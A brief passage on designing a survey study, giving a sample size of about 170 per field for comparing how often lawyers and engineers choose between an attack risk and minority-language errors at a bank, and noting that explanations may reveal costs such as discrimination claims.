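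With about 170 people from each field, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 35% of one field and 50% of another chose the attack. The researchers should also ask participants to explain their choices. A lawyer might choose the minority-language mistakes because she expects a discrimination claim to cost the bank another $5 million. She would then be using the same standard as the engineer, but including a cost that the table left out.
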